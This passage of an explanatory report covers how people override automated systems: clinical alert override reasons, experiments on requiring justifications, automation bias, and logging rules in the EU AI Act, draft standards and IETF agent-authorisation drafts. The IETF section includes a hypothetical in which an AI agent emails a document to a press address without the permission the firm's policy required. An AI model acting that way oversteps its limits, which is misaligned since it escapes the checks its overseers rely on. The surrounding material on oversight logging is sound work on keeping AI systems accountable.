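The physicians were not entirely to blame, because no entry on the menu stated a fact about the patient. A physician who wanted to record that a patient had taken the same two drugs safely for years had to type it. Physicians typed comments for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and about two thirds of those comments were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the others were helpful, such as one explaining that a patient was struggling with refills due at different times and had therefore received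 all the prescriptions that day.

Other comments, such as "as order by consultant dr.", suggest that the person who clicked was carrying out someone else's decision. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, had the same difficulty when studying alerts about drug doses for patients with weak kidneys. They left 39 prescriptions by physician assistants out of part of their analysis because they could not tell whether the supervising physicians had seen the alerts. In cases like these, a reviewer may misidentify who made the decision even if the log correctly records who was at the keyboard.

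How informative a reason is depends partly on who reads it. In the Veterans Affairs study, two raters with pharmacy training judged whether each reason would help the pharmacist who had to approve the order. They counted a reason as useful if it showed that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had taken steps to limit the harm. About 43% of the reasons given for overriding critical alerts met this standard. When overrides with no reason entered are included, only 20% of critical-alert overrides had a useful reason.

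The raters rejected "patient has been taking combination", for example, unless the prescriber added that the patient had been well on it. That standard is sensible for a pharmacist, who would otherwise have to telephone the prescriber. An independent reviewer might value the same words more highly because, unlike "clinical judgement", they contain a claim that someone can check against the pharmacy's records.

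### Checking reasons against the chart

The practices that Slight and colleagues studied used a more specific list of reasons. Prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9% of overrides, "will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9% and "patient has already tolerated combination" for 15.7%. They chose "other" for 19.7%, but typed an explanation for only 3.6% of all overrides. "No reasonable alternatives" was chosen only twice.

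An expert panel first judged whether each override was clinically defensible. It classed 158 of the 496 as inappropriate, in many cases because the drugs together could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage the heart. A pharmacist then read the charts for the remaining 338, applying a fixed criterion to each reason. If the reason was a promise to monitor, the right laboratory test had to have been ordered within three days for methotrexate and twelve weeks for lithium. A physician independently reviewed 80 of the charts, and the two reviewers agreed closely.

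| Reason chosen | What the chart had to show | Cases that passed |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | The right test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | The recommended dose change or, if the alert named no dose, monitoring and any change that proved necessary | 21 of 35 |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Enough time on the newer drug (five half-lives, a half-life being the time the body takes to clear half of it) | 63 of 78 |

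In the first result, nearly two thirds of the promises to monitor have no matching test in the chart. This does not show that the prescribers were lying, because the chart cannot show what they intended. A prescriber may have meant to order the test and forgotten, or a clinic outside the network may have done it.

The override reason "already tolerated" is a claim about the past, so it can be checked against the patient's chart. The study's detailed results support the claim in 63 of the 78 cases where it was used. The abstract suggests a worse result, because it gives the total of 78 alongside the remark that there was "no evidence to confirm this".

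Even this figure may overstate how carefully prescribers chose their reasons. Among the 80 patients whose prescribers chose "other" and typed nothing, 47 had earlier prescriptions for both drugs, so "already tolerated" might well have been true of many of them too. A prescriber who picked that entry at random would often have been right, although the comparison is rough because the study applied slightly different tests to the two groups. Slight and colleagues suspect that some prescribers chose any reason that would let them proceed. When such a reason happens to be true, a chart review cannot show whether it influenced the decision.

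The sample was also limited to the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, who may also have been the most careless. In the kidney study, which drew on the same group of practices over the same three years, Cho and colleagues judged 28% of overrides by the most frequent overriders to be appropriate, against 32% for the others. The small difference is somewhat reassuring, but it reflects the quality of their decisions rather than the truth of their reasons, and only 35 prescribers took part.

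The kidney study also shows why whether a reason is true and whether the override was appropriate need separate judgements. Prescribers gave "patient has tolerated this drug in the past" for 180 overrides, and the reviewers judged only 58 of these appropriate. The reason may still have been true for the other 122, because a patient can tolerate a drug for years and still need a lower dose once the kidneys weaken. For some overrides, both appropriate and inappropriate, the reviewers had difficulty finding any evidence for the stated reason.

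The opposite mismatch, a defensible override with an unsuitable reason, occurred with "new evidence supports therapy of this type", which prescribers chose 20 times. The reviewers accepted eight of these overrides, but on other grounds. The patient's kidney readings had stayed close to the limit, or the physician had first tried a substitute or started with the lowest dose.

### When the reason blames the software

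A hospital needs to know when prescribers override an alert because it is wrong, so that it can correct the rule. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) tested a reason code meant to record this in six intensive care units at a US hospital between June and November 2016. Prescribers used "inaccurate warning" for 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1.0%. Reviewers compared 93 of these with the patients' charts and found the override appropriate for 40 of 48 allergy alerts and 21 of 30 dose alerts, but for none of the 15 drug interaction alerts.

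The reviewers counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely. Few interaction alerts could be inaccurate by that standard, which may be why all 15 interaction reasons appeared false. The researchers suggest that the prescribers may have relied on the close monitoring in intensive care. If so, they chose "inaccurate warning" to record that the risk was under control. Nobody can tell from the log, because the software did not let anyone who chose a code add a comment.

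Little changed when the prescribers were right. Many of the allergy alerts were wrong because the patient's allergy list was out of date or mistaken, yet only one allergy entry in the sample was corrected during the patient's stay. The hospital also had not yet routinely used the code to improve its alerts.

Results from single hospitals do not combine into a general rate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For overrides of drug interaction alerts, the range judged appropriate was wider, from 0% to 95%. The 0% comes from the 15 intensive care cases, which the researchers had selected by their unusual reason code, so it does not represent interaction alerts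 in general.

The most common reasons across the 23 studies were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". These reasons also most need checking. Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that the physicians knew of the danger or had monitored the patient. They describe one prescriber who overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin, saying the patient had taken it before without a reaction, and the patient then developed a rash.

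### Asking too early

The reasons people give for overriding software depend partly on when it asks for them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, using 2021 and 2022 data from 15 US primary-care clinics. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it before continuing.

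Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 661 of those cases (89%), they chose an entry saying what they would do next, such as repeating the blood pressure measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. Often they could not truthfully give any other answer because the visit had barely begun. One doctor typed, "Never met him yet. This field is too early."

Samal and colleagues take these choices as a sign that the doctors understood the advice and had good clinical reasons to wait. They may be right, but a doctor who only wanted to start the visit could have clicked the same entries. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would need to check the charts, as Slight's team did. Here, that would mean looking for a second blood pressure reading.

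Doctors could also choose "remind me next visit", which required no justification. They did so for 182 alerts and postponed 18 of them again at a later visit. The researchers acknowledge that doctors may have postponed alerts to avoid giving a reason. A reviewer who looked only at entries marked "override" would miss these postponements.

### When the log mislabels the act

A recorded reason is of little use if the log is wrong about what the person did. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians whom the log showed as complying with an alert then prescribed the same drug again. The study therefore counted these cases as overrides, rather than successes, when the physician wrote an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours.

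Records of responses to the blood pressure alert could mislead in a similar way. Clicking "accept" only put the suggested orders in a basket, and the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed only 32.5% of the blood tests they had put there, so an entry showing that the doctor accepted the advice usually did not mean that the patient received what the alert suggested.

Some doctors also accepted the alert's advice by mistake. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which patients told their doctors about orders the doctors had apparently signed in error. One patient had noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it.

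### Machine-learning tools and medicine cabinets

A rule-based alert can show the rule that triggered it, so the prescriber knows what they are disagreeing with. Someone who rejects a machine-learning tool's diagnosis may be able to cite only their own reading of the case. Two studies of such tools report how often clinicians reject them, which is easier to measure than why.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* tested clinicians on stored images rather than in everyday practice. They made an initial diagnosis, saw the software's and then gave a final one. Their initial diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they rejected its recommendation in 104 of those. They were right in only 33 of the 104. Professors accepted the software's recommendation less often than trainees did, but were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

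The researchers could score these rejections because they knew the correct diagnosis for each image, which a hospital usually does not know when a clinician overrides the software. The scores do not show why clinicians rejected the software's answers. A clinician may have seen something the software missed, distrusted the software in general or preferred their own first impression. In 14 of the 104 cases, though, the clinician's final diagnosis matched neither the software's answer nor their own first one.

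Override rates can suggest why clinicians reject an AI's output. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode 49.3% of a language model's diagnoses when the model rated their transparency as moderate, and 14.9% in the highest category. It reports 73.9% for the lowest category, but its count of 99 out of 157 is 63%. The pattern suggests that clinicians reject diagnoses with little support, but they may have been reacting to difficult cases as much as to poor explanations, because the model based its ratings partly on how much supporting data the patient's record contained.

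Overrides of automated medicine cabinets on hospital wards are different because the nurse bypasses a safeguard without disputing a recommendation. The override function lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that nurses often do this when there is no emergency. The causes include queues at the cabinet, late prescriptions from doctors, confusion about which overrides the rules allow, and insufficient training. These are problems with how the ward runs, so a list of clinical reasons is unlikely to include them, and nurses are unlikely to volunteer them.

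The method of checking used in hospitals also works in a bank, but the percentages do not carry over, because a bank officer may see far fewer alerts and have more time for each. In the payment case, "verified with customer" is a claim about something that has already happened, so a reviewer can test it. The model held the transfer at 14:02 and the officer released it at 14:06, so the reviewer can search the bank's telephone records for a call between those times. A call would not prove that the officer asked the right questions. If there is no call, the officer may have reached the customer some other way, and the reviewer would need to ask how.

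## Experiments on asking people to give a reason

Asking people for a reason can change their decision as well as record it. An officer who has to type a reason before releasing a payment may check more carefully, give up, or type anything the form will accept. Hospital logs cannot show which of these is common because they lack a comparison group that made the same decisions without a prompt, but experiments can include one.

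### Antibiotics and the typed justification

The largest trial studied doctors and other clinicians, who often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds against the guidelines. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) randomised 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive up to three interventions for 18 months. In one of these, "accountable justification", clinicians were asked to type a reason when they prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection.

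The research group had already used this prompt in a pilot. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review of such trials, reports that the prompt summarised the guideline and warned that the clinician's reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason.

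Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of relevant visits in practices with the prompt, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices, which received only education about the guidelines. Most of the fall in practices with the prompt would therefore probably have happened without it. The estimated effect of the prompt is the difference between the two falls, about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

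The pilot had found no effect, but it was tiny. In Persell and colleagues' *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), the prescribing rate fell by 8.0 points among the three clinicians who received only the justification prompt and by 8.6 points among the four who received no intervention. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, another review, gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29. The prompt could therefore have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a prescription, so the pilot hardly counts against the larger trial.

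The effect faded after the prompt was removed. According to USC Today, the rate in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the year after the trial, while the control group's fell from 14% to 12%, shrinking the gap from about eight points to about two. The rate rose less, from 4.8% to 6.3%, among clinicians who had received monthly emails comparing them with their best-performing colleagues. According to Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggested that careful prescribing had become part of these clinicians' professional self-image, whereas the justification depended on the software asking for it.

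It is hard to tell which part of the prompt worked, because clinicians saw the guideline again, had to type, knew that colleagues might read the result, and faced an embarrassing default if they left the box empty. A private menu with an entry like "physician approved override" has almost none of these features, so the trial gives little reason to expect such a menu to have the same effect. The trial measured inappropriate prescriptions, and a fall in those cannot show whether the prompt deterred clinicians from prescribing antibiotics to patients who needed them.

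### Forecasters who change the software's number

Researchers can count both kinds of mistake in forecasting experiments. Companies use software to project sales from past figures, and their staff then adjust the projections by hand. Some adjustments are sensible, because the software may not account for next month's promotion, but many are not. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin found evidence of excessive adjustment in four large companies.

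Goodwin (2000), in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, tested three ways of making people adjust more selectively:

- The software's forecast stood unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it.
- The forecaster had to record a reason for any change.
- The forecaster entered the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast.

The explicit request and the recorded reason both led people to make better use of the software's forecasts and improved accuracy. Entering the size of the adjustment was less successful. Goodwin measured accuracy, so losing useful adjustments would have lowered the measured accuracy. It still improved, so the reason requirement seems to have prevented more harmful changes than helpful ones, or at least prevented larger errors than it caused.

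The explicit request helped even though it didn't ask for an explanation. Part of the benefit of requiring a reason may therefore come from the extra step, which discourages idle changes. If so, a reason prompt can improve decisions even when the reasons people enter are worthless as evidence, and better decisions after a company introduces one do not show that the reasons in its log have become more accurate.

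### Accountability for following the software

People who supervise software can also fail by accepting a wrong output. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on automation instead of one's own checks **automation bias**. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured it with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. About half of them had an automated aid that told them which button to press and when. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and only one student followed none.

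An override log of that session would be nearly empty. If a rule had required a reason for each override, a student who followed all six wrong instructions would not have had to give one.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Psychologists usually define accountability as the pressure to justify a judgement or decision (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*). Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. They were accountable both when they followed the automated aid and when they did not.

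The result did not clearly carry over to professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots similar problems in a simulated cockpit, and making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots already answer for their decisions, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way.

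### Reasons for accepting AI advice

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested written reasons with current AI more directly. Students in a university data science course each wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from the language model GPT-4.1. Four suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The main comparison, with 129 students, was between those who only accepted or rejected each suggestion and those who also had to justify each choice in writing.

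| | No reason required | Reason required for every choice |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

Students accepted sound suggestions 45 points more often than flawed ones when they had to give a reason, but only 16 points more often when they did not. The requirement made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones without making them more suspicious of AI in general, which is what an organisation would want from its supervisors.

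The students' written justifications were weaker than their decisions. Tao and colleagues found that many students engaged with the task superficially and lacked the knowledge to spot some flaws. They also note that their experiment shows the effect of requiring a justification but not what causes it. Like Goodwin's forecasters, the students may have benefited as much from slowing down as from writing out their reasons. The conditions were also favourable, since little depended on the outcome and half of the suggestions were bad. A supervisor whose system is wrong once in a thousand cases would have far fewer errors to find and would probably tire of writing justifications.

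Related experiments use **cognitive forcing functions**, which make users engage with a task before they can proceed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort, but participants found a different prompt more helpful. An organisation that chose its prompt by staff preference could easily choose a less effective one.

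Such prompts do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

### When only the person who overrides must explain

Most of the hospital systems described earlier asked for a reason only when the prescriber went against the software, so disagreeing took more effort than agreeing. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) build a mathematical model in which such burdens affect decisions. They argue that people may treat a recommendation as the default and find it burdensome to deviate, as when a judge is reluctant to overrule a high-risk rating.

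A simpler calculation shows what an extra cost does. Suppose an officer gains one unit by overriding a wrong output and loses one unit by overriding a right one. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, and *c* the trouble of giving a reason. Overriding is worthwhile if

*p* − (1 − *p*) > *c*, or *p* > (1 + *c*)/2.

If giving a reason takes no effort, the officer should override whenever the output is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the effort, *c*, is 0.2, that threshold rises to 60%. An officer who is 55% sure that the software is wrong will then let its decision stand, even though overriding it is more likely to be right. If accepting the output also requires a reason, and giving it takes the same effort, the effort cancels out and the threshold returns to 50%.

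The calculation assumes that officers judge their own chances well, but people often do not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who decide on bail with an algorithm's advice. In their discretionary overrides, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random. The study analysed court decisions and did not test the effect of asking for reasons, but it suggests that discouraging overrides would improve most of these judges' decisions. It could also deter the minority whose overrides were good, because a prompt for a reason discourages people who are unsure or busy, and they are not necessarily the ones who are wrong.

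Discouraging only the overrides that have no basis in the case would help more. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes research on loan decisions, where people disagreed with an algorithm more often when its stated rationale seemed inconsistent. Those disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision, while excessive disagreement made decisions worse. Asking people "which fact in this case conflicts with the output?" may therefore work better than asking for "a reason", though the study did not test this.

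Scrutiny can also push people towards overriding. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had cause to worry about how others saw them rejected good AI recommendations in favour of their own worse judgement. Their accuracy was 78.2%, 2.7 points lower than the comparison group's. When others can see their reasons, people probably defer to the software or override it depending on which their audience admires.

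Requiring a reason only for overrides also distorts the evidence. Suppose one officer at the bank releases a fraudulent payment that the model had held, and another ignores doubts about a fraudulent payment that the model had passed. The reviewer finds a written reason from the first officer and nothing from the second. The first mistake is therefore easier to examine and criticise, and staff who notice this have another motive not to override the model.

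Asking for a reason every time someone accepts an output would put reasons for acceptances in the log alongside those for overrides, but in a busy workplace it would probably fill the log with the kind of gibberish that hospital physicians typed. A bank could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, say one in fifty, and tell the officer after they open the case but before they decide. None of these experiments tested sampling, but it would at least give the bank some written reasons for agreement to compare with those for overrides.

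### From clinics and forecasts to supervising AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI systems is that people override less when overriding takes more effort. Whether this is a benefit depends on how good their overrides are. In the antibiotic trial, the researchers counted prescriptions that the guidelines advised against, so fewer was nearly always better. People supervise AI systems partly because nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, and for some errors a human override may be the last chance to catch them.

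Forecasting is closer to this situation, since the forecaster sometimes knows something that the software does not. But forecasters make similar decisions repeatedly, have time to think and eventually see the true figures. A fraud officer who refuses a genuine payment may never learn that it was genuine. The stakes in a real job could also change the size or direction of an effect. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure made people's reliance on AI advice more appropriate under some conditions and less so under others.

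None of this evidence supports asking for a reason before an emergency stop. The operator in the Tempe crash would have had no time to give one. The system should let the person act at once and ask for the reason afterwards.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A person can give a false reason without lying. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot observe what caused their decisions and so offer a plausible explanation instead. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost all said it had not.

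Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that many such experiments find a cause by comparing groups, which no single participant can do. An officer who sees a fraud score of 0.91 does not know what they would have done at 0.61. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, questioned whether position was the shoppers' reason. If shoppers worked from left to right and each new pair seemed slightly better, "better quality" was an honest report of their judgement, even though the order had influenced it. On this view, which is milder and more useful to a reviewer, people can report what they were thinking but not everything that led them to think it.

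In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this **choice blindness**.

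People may remember an important decision better than a trivial choice between two strangers' faces. Some participants may also have come to like the face in front of them and described that preference sincerely. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but had a trained interviewer help participants recall how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. Skilled questioning can apparently recover much that a quick "why?" does not.

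The experiment suggests that in cases like Horizon, if an interviewer shows someone an entry under their name and asks why they made it, the person might sincerely explain an act they never performed. An interviewer should ask what the person remembers before showing them the log.

A sensible reason is also weak evidence of a good decision. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants supervised simulated drones and could readily justify their choices. One wrote, "The camera broke, I couldn't continue the flight path". But their results showed that they found the task hard. Participants whose screen offered only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, although they made better decisions. A reviewer therefore needs to know what else the person could have chosen, as well as the reason they gave.

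### Reasons written at once and reasons written later

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people report their thinking most reliably while it is still in their attention, and less reliably when someone later asks them for a general explanation. This supports asking for a reason close to the time of the decision, though the answer may still be untrue.

Knowing how things turned out also makes people's later accounts less reliable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original answers.

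A reason written even a minute after the act may be a defence of it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, found that people who expected to justify their views to an audience whose opinions they didn't know thought in more complex ways if they had not yet committed themselves to a position. People who had already committed themselves mostly looked for ways to support their position. A request for a reason that is meant to improve the decision has to come before the person acts, wherever there is time.

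In the payment case, the officer chose "verified with customer" at 14:06, before anyone at the bank knew that the transfer was fraudulent. The entry may be careless or untrue, but hindsight cannot have influenced it. When interviewed in August, the officer knows about the fraud and may honestly remember more doubt, or a more thorough check, than there was. The reviewer should keep the two accounts separate and ask about any difference between them.

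## What laws, standards and current products require or record

The duty officer's entry at 14:06 helps the reviewer only if the bank's software recorded it and the bank kept it. Laws, technical standards and software makers' choices largely determine whether both happen, and the resulting records vary widely in how many of the reviewer's questions they could answer. Few of them require a reason for the override, and some don't clearly require a record of what the person did.

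### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the providers that develop high-risk AI systems and the deployers that use them. High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment. Article 12 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation.

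For most systems, Article 12 states these purposes but does not list the fields needed to serve them. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that providers must work out what data to log from their own risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, objects that Article 12 does not establish which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company that claims "a person reviews every rejected applicant" could therefore have a compliant log and still be unable to prove the claim.

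Article 12 sets more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must record at least when each use started and ended, which database was searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14(5), quoted in AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for some police, migration, border and asylum uses.

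Even this list omits the outcome of the check. If two officers reject one match and confirm another, the minimum record of each contains only the times, the database, the face and the officers' names. A reviewer would know whom to interview but not what the officers had decided. The record of a search that found no match can also omit the face, because the list covers input data only for searches that found one.

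Under Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. Neither point requires the system to record these actions.

A provider may still have to log overrides under Article 12. If doctors reject half of a diagnostic tool's results, those rejections are plainly relevant to monitoring how well it works. This seems the better reading, but a count of rejections, without names or reasons, might be enough to comply. Article 12 also does not clearly cover overrides made in other software, because it applies to the AI system's own log. In the payment case, the payment is released in the bank's case system.

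These duties probably would not apply to the fraud model anyway. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

For systems that qualify, Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that EU financial law requires. The six-month minimum would have been just enough for a reviewer who arrived five months after the transfer, but the logs might have been gone by October.

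Article 73(6) protects the AI system as evidence after a serious incident. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps a reviewer who needs to know which version was running or wants to run it again. But the provider may make such changes after informing the authorities, and the provision does not mention records kept in other systems, such as the officer's note.

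None of these high-risk duties applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's first substantive amendment to the Act postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including the three above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. According to Modulos, a compliance software vendor, systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some systems in use today may therefore never have to keep an Article 12 log.

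### Guidance and unfinished standards

A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a much fuller list of fields, though it is not legally binding. It lists 19 things that an AI record often contains, including a unique identifier, the identity of the user or system that logged the event, the time of each action, the model's version and settings, its inputs and outputs, and links to related records. A log with all of these would show much of what the system proposed and what someone did. The general list does not include a reason, which appears only in an example about staff promotions, where the record includes each decision and its justification.

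The guide's section on human oversight says little about overrides. Its example is an insulin delivery system, and the suggested record covers doses, glucose levels, alerts and other medicines. The entry closest to a human intervention is a doctor's change to the prescribed dose. If a patient stopped the system because a reading looked wrong, the record might show only a gap in the doses.

AESIA's advice on preservation is more useful. It says organisations should authorise and document any destruction of records, and cannot destroy records involved in a legal process until someone authorises it. In the promotions example, an independent professional who neither develops nor administers the system captures the records, which would make it harder for the people under review to shape the evidence.

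Two technical standards may eventually make Article 12 more concrete. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard links the technical work to the AI Act and creates a presumption of conformity, so authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirements. Neither standard was finished at the end of September 2026. According to Zhao, the international one was at the final-draft stage and the European one was under approval.

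VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the international standard, on which voting ran until February 2026. In that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight each trigger logging. An intervention by a user or operator should therefore produce a log entry, which is more than Article 12 expressly requires.

For that entry, the draft concentrates on errors, with fields for codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. It also includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The summary mentions neither the reason for an intervention nor the output the person rejected, though the full text may cover them. The draft includes a sample data structure but does not require a fixed format, so two organisations could both follow the draft and produce logs that a reviewer cannot easily compare.

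### Permission records for AI agents

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for AI agents to prove their identity and obtain permission to act, based on existing standards. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft and replaced it in September 2026 with its own version, "AI Identity Management System". IETF drafts create no legal duties, but the authors work at companies including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, so their ideas may well reach products.

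The July text, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires a tamper-evident audit log with at least seven kinds of information:

- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system for which the agent acts, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision to authorise it or not
- a timestamp and a correlation identifier
- the risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of permission or other remedy, and its cause

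The September version also has seven minimum fields. Zhao points out that the requested action need not include the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. In the payment case, such a log could show that someone authorised the release of a payment without showing its amount (EUR 48,000) or recipient. Another IETF draft, by an individual contributor, would fix this with a signed record tied to the exact request that someone authorised before the agent sent it.

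The July list is more helpful on authority. A log that includes withdrawals of permission would distinguish Janssen's two versions of 3 March, one with valid authority and one without, if someone entered the withdrawal. The list also requires a cause for each withdrawal, but it does not require a reason when a person approves or refuses a single action. Nor does it require the agent's version.

The draft requires an agent to obtain permission from a separate authorisation server, which can, for example, send a request to the user's phone. The agent may ask the user to confirm an action in the agent's own window, but that click does not count as authorisation.

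Zhao uses a hypothetical case to show why this matters. A firm's policy requires a person to use the authorisation server to approve each external email that has an attachment. The firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window, and the mail system records the delivery. If the server's log is complete and contains no permission for the email, the agent broke the policy. The chat log shows only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account.

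The server gives a reviewer a record of approvals that was not written by the agent, but it may not record refusals. Under the IETF draft, the agent should turn a user's confirmation into a request to the server, but the draft has no matching instruction for when a user clicks "no". A refusal might therefore exist only in the agent's own log. According to the draft, the phone method also does not suit confirmations in the middle of a task, when a user may want to correct the agent.

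### Cars, medicines and securities

Some rules written for other technologies require records to show more. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed, at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver. The driver can override the system at any time, and a recorder in the car must capture enough to determine how the driver and the system interacted.

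Section 8 of the regulation lists the events that the recorder must store, including each activation and deactivation, each request for the driver to take over, and each emergency manoeuvre. Each entry needs a date, a time and, where appropriate, a reason. The software version in use must also be identifiable.

The car selects the reason from a fixed list. For a deactivation, the list distinguishes a driver who used the off switch from one who steered, braked or accelerated. For a takeover request, the reasons include a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks, and a system failure. These reasons are more reliable than most reasons people choose, because they describe what the car detected. But they cannot show why the driver acted, so swerving to avoid a dog and knocking the wheel by accident could produce the same entry.

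The timestamps have a resolution of one second, which is too coarse to show the order of events in a sequence like the end of the Tempe crash. The regulation deals with this by requiring entries with the same timestamp to show their order.

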